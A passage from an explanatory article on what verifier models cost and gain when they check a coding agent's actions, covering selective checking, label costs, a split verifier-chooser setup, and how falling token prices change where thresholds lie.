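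Selective checking clearly cost less than checking everything. The 1.7-point gain in issues resolved is less certain, because it is not much larger than the paper's margins of about 0.9 to 1.4 points. Training seems to have helped mainly by making the verifier more selective, since the agent resolved almost as many issues with the untrained one. A second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also gained 1.7 points at 13% higher cost, even though the verifier had never trained on its actions.

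The researchers count the small verifier's running cost as zero in the 1.09 figure, even though it scores every action to determine whether a further check is needed. The true cost is somewhat higher, particularly for anyone who has to rent a processor to run the verifier.

It also leaves out the labels. At 5 units each, as in the worked example, 30,000 labels would take 150,000 units. If the small verifier used 1 unit per check instead of the strong one's 5, it would save that much after 37,500 checks, not counting the training. That is reasonable for a busy service but not for a one-off project. The estimate also assumes that the small verifier makes no more errors than its teacher, and that a new generator doesn't make kinds of mistakes the small verifier wasn't trained to catch.

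On a subset of 202 tasks, the researchers also had the small verifier decide when to check and MiniMax-M2.7 choose among the actions. This resolved 73.3% of issues, compared with 72.0% when the small verifier did both and 68.5% with no check. The 1.3-point gain over the small verifier alone is well within the margin of error. The division of labour still makes sense, because noticing that something may be wrong takes less ability than choosing the best alternative, and the expensive model runs only when the small verifier calls for a check.

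### Which conclusions will date quickly?

Prices are falling so fast that any threshold in dollars soon goes out of date. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that token prices for a given level of benchmark performance may be falling between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. It also cites a study that found the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only about 3-fold on the 2024 AIME, so the rate for any one task is very uncertain.

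If all prices fell tenfold a year, the 8-cent threshold for strong checking in the worked example would drop to 0.8 cents after one year. At the same rate, Zellinger and Thomson's $0.10 threshold from July 2025 would now be under half a cent. The loss from a wrong medical note or a broken program doesn't fall with the price of tokens, so strong checks become worthwhile for more tasks as prices fall.

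Falling prices can also remove the reason for a loop that exists only to save money. The strong model in the example solves problems at 85% accuracy for 20 units. A year later, that accuracy might cost about 2 units, less than the small model and its self-checks cost today. A team that spends months building a cheap generator with a strong verifier may find that a new cheap model does just as well alone.

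Comparisons measured in compute should stay valid longer, because they depend on how long a check is relative to an answer and how much accuracy each one adds. They can still change as models improve, because a better verifier needs fewer checks and a better generator leaves fewer errors to catch.

If the strong verifier is a human expert, the price of their time won't fall tenfold in a year. As everything else gets cheaper, that time becomes a larger share of the total cost, so it makes sense to spend more on model checks to decide which answers the expert needs to see.
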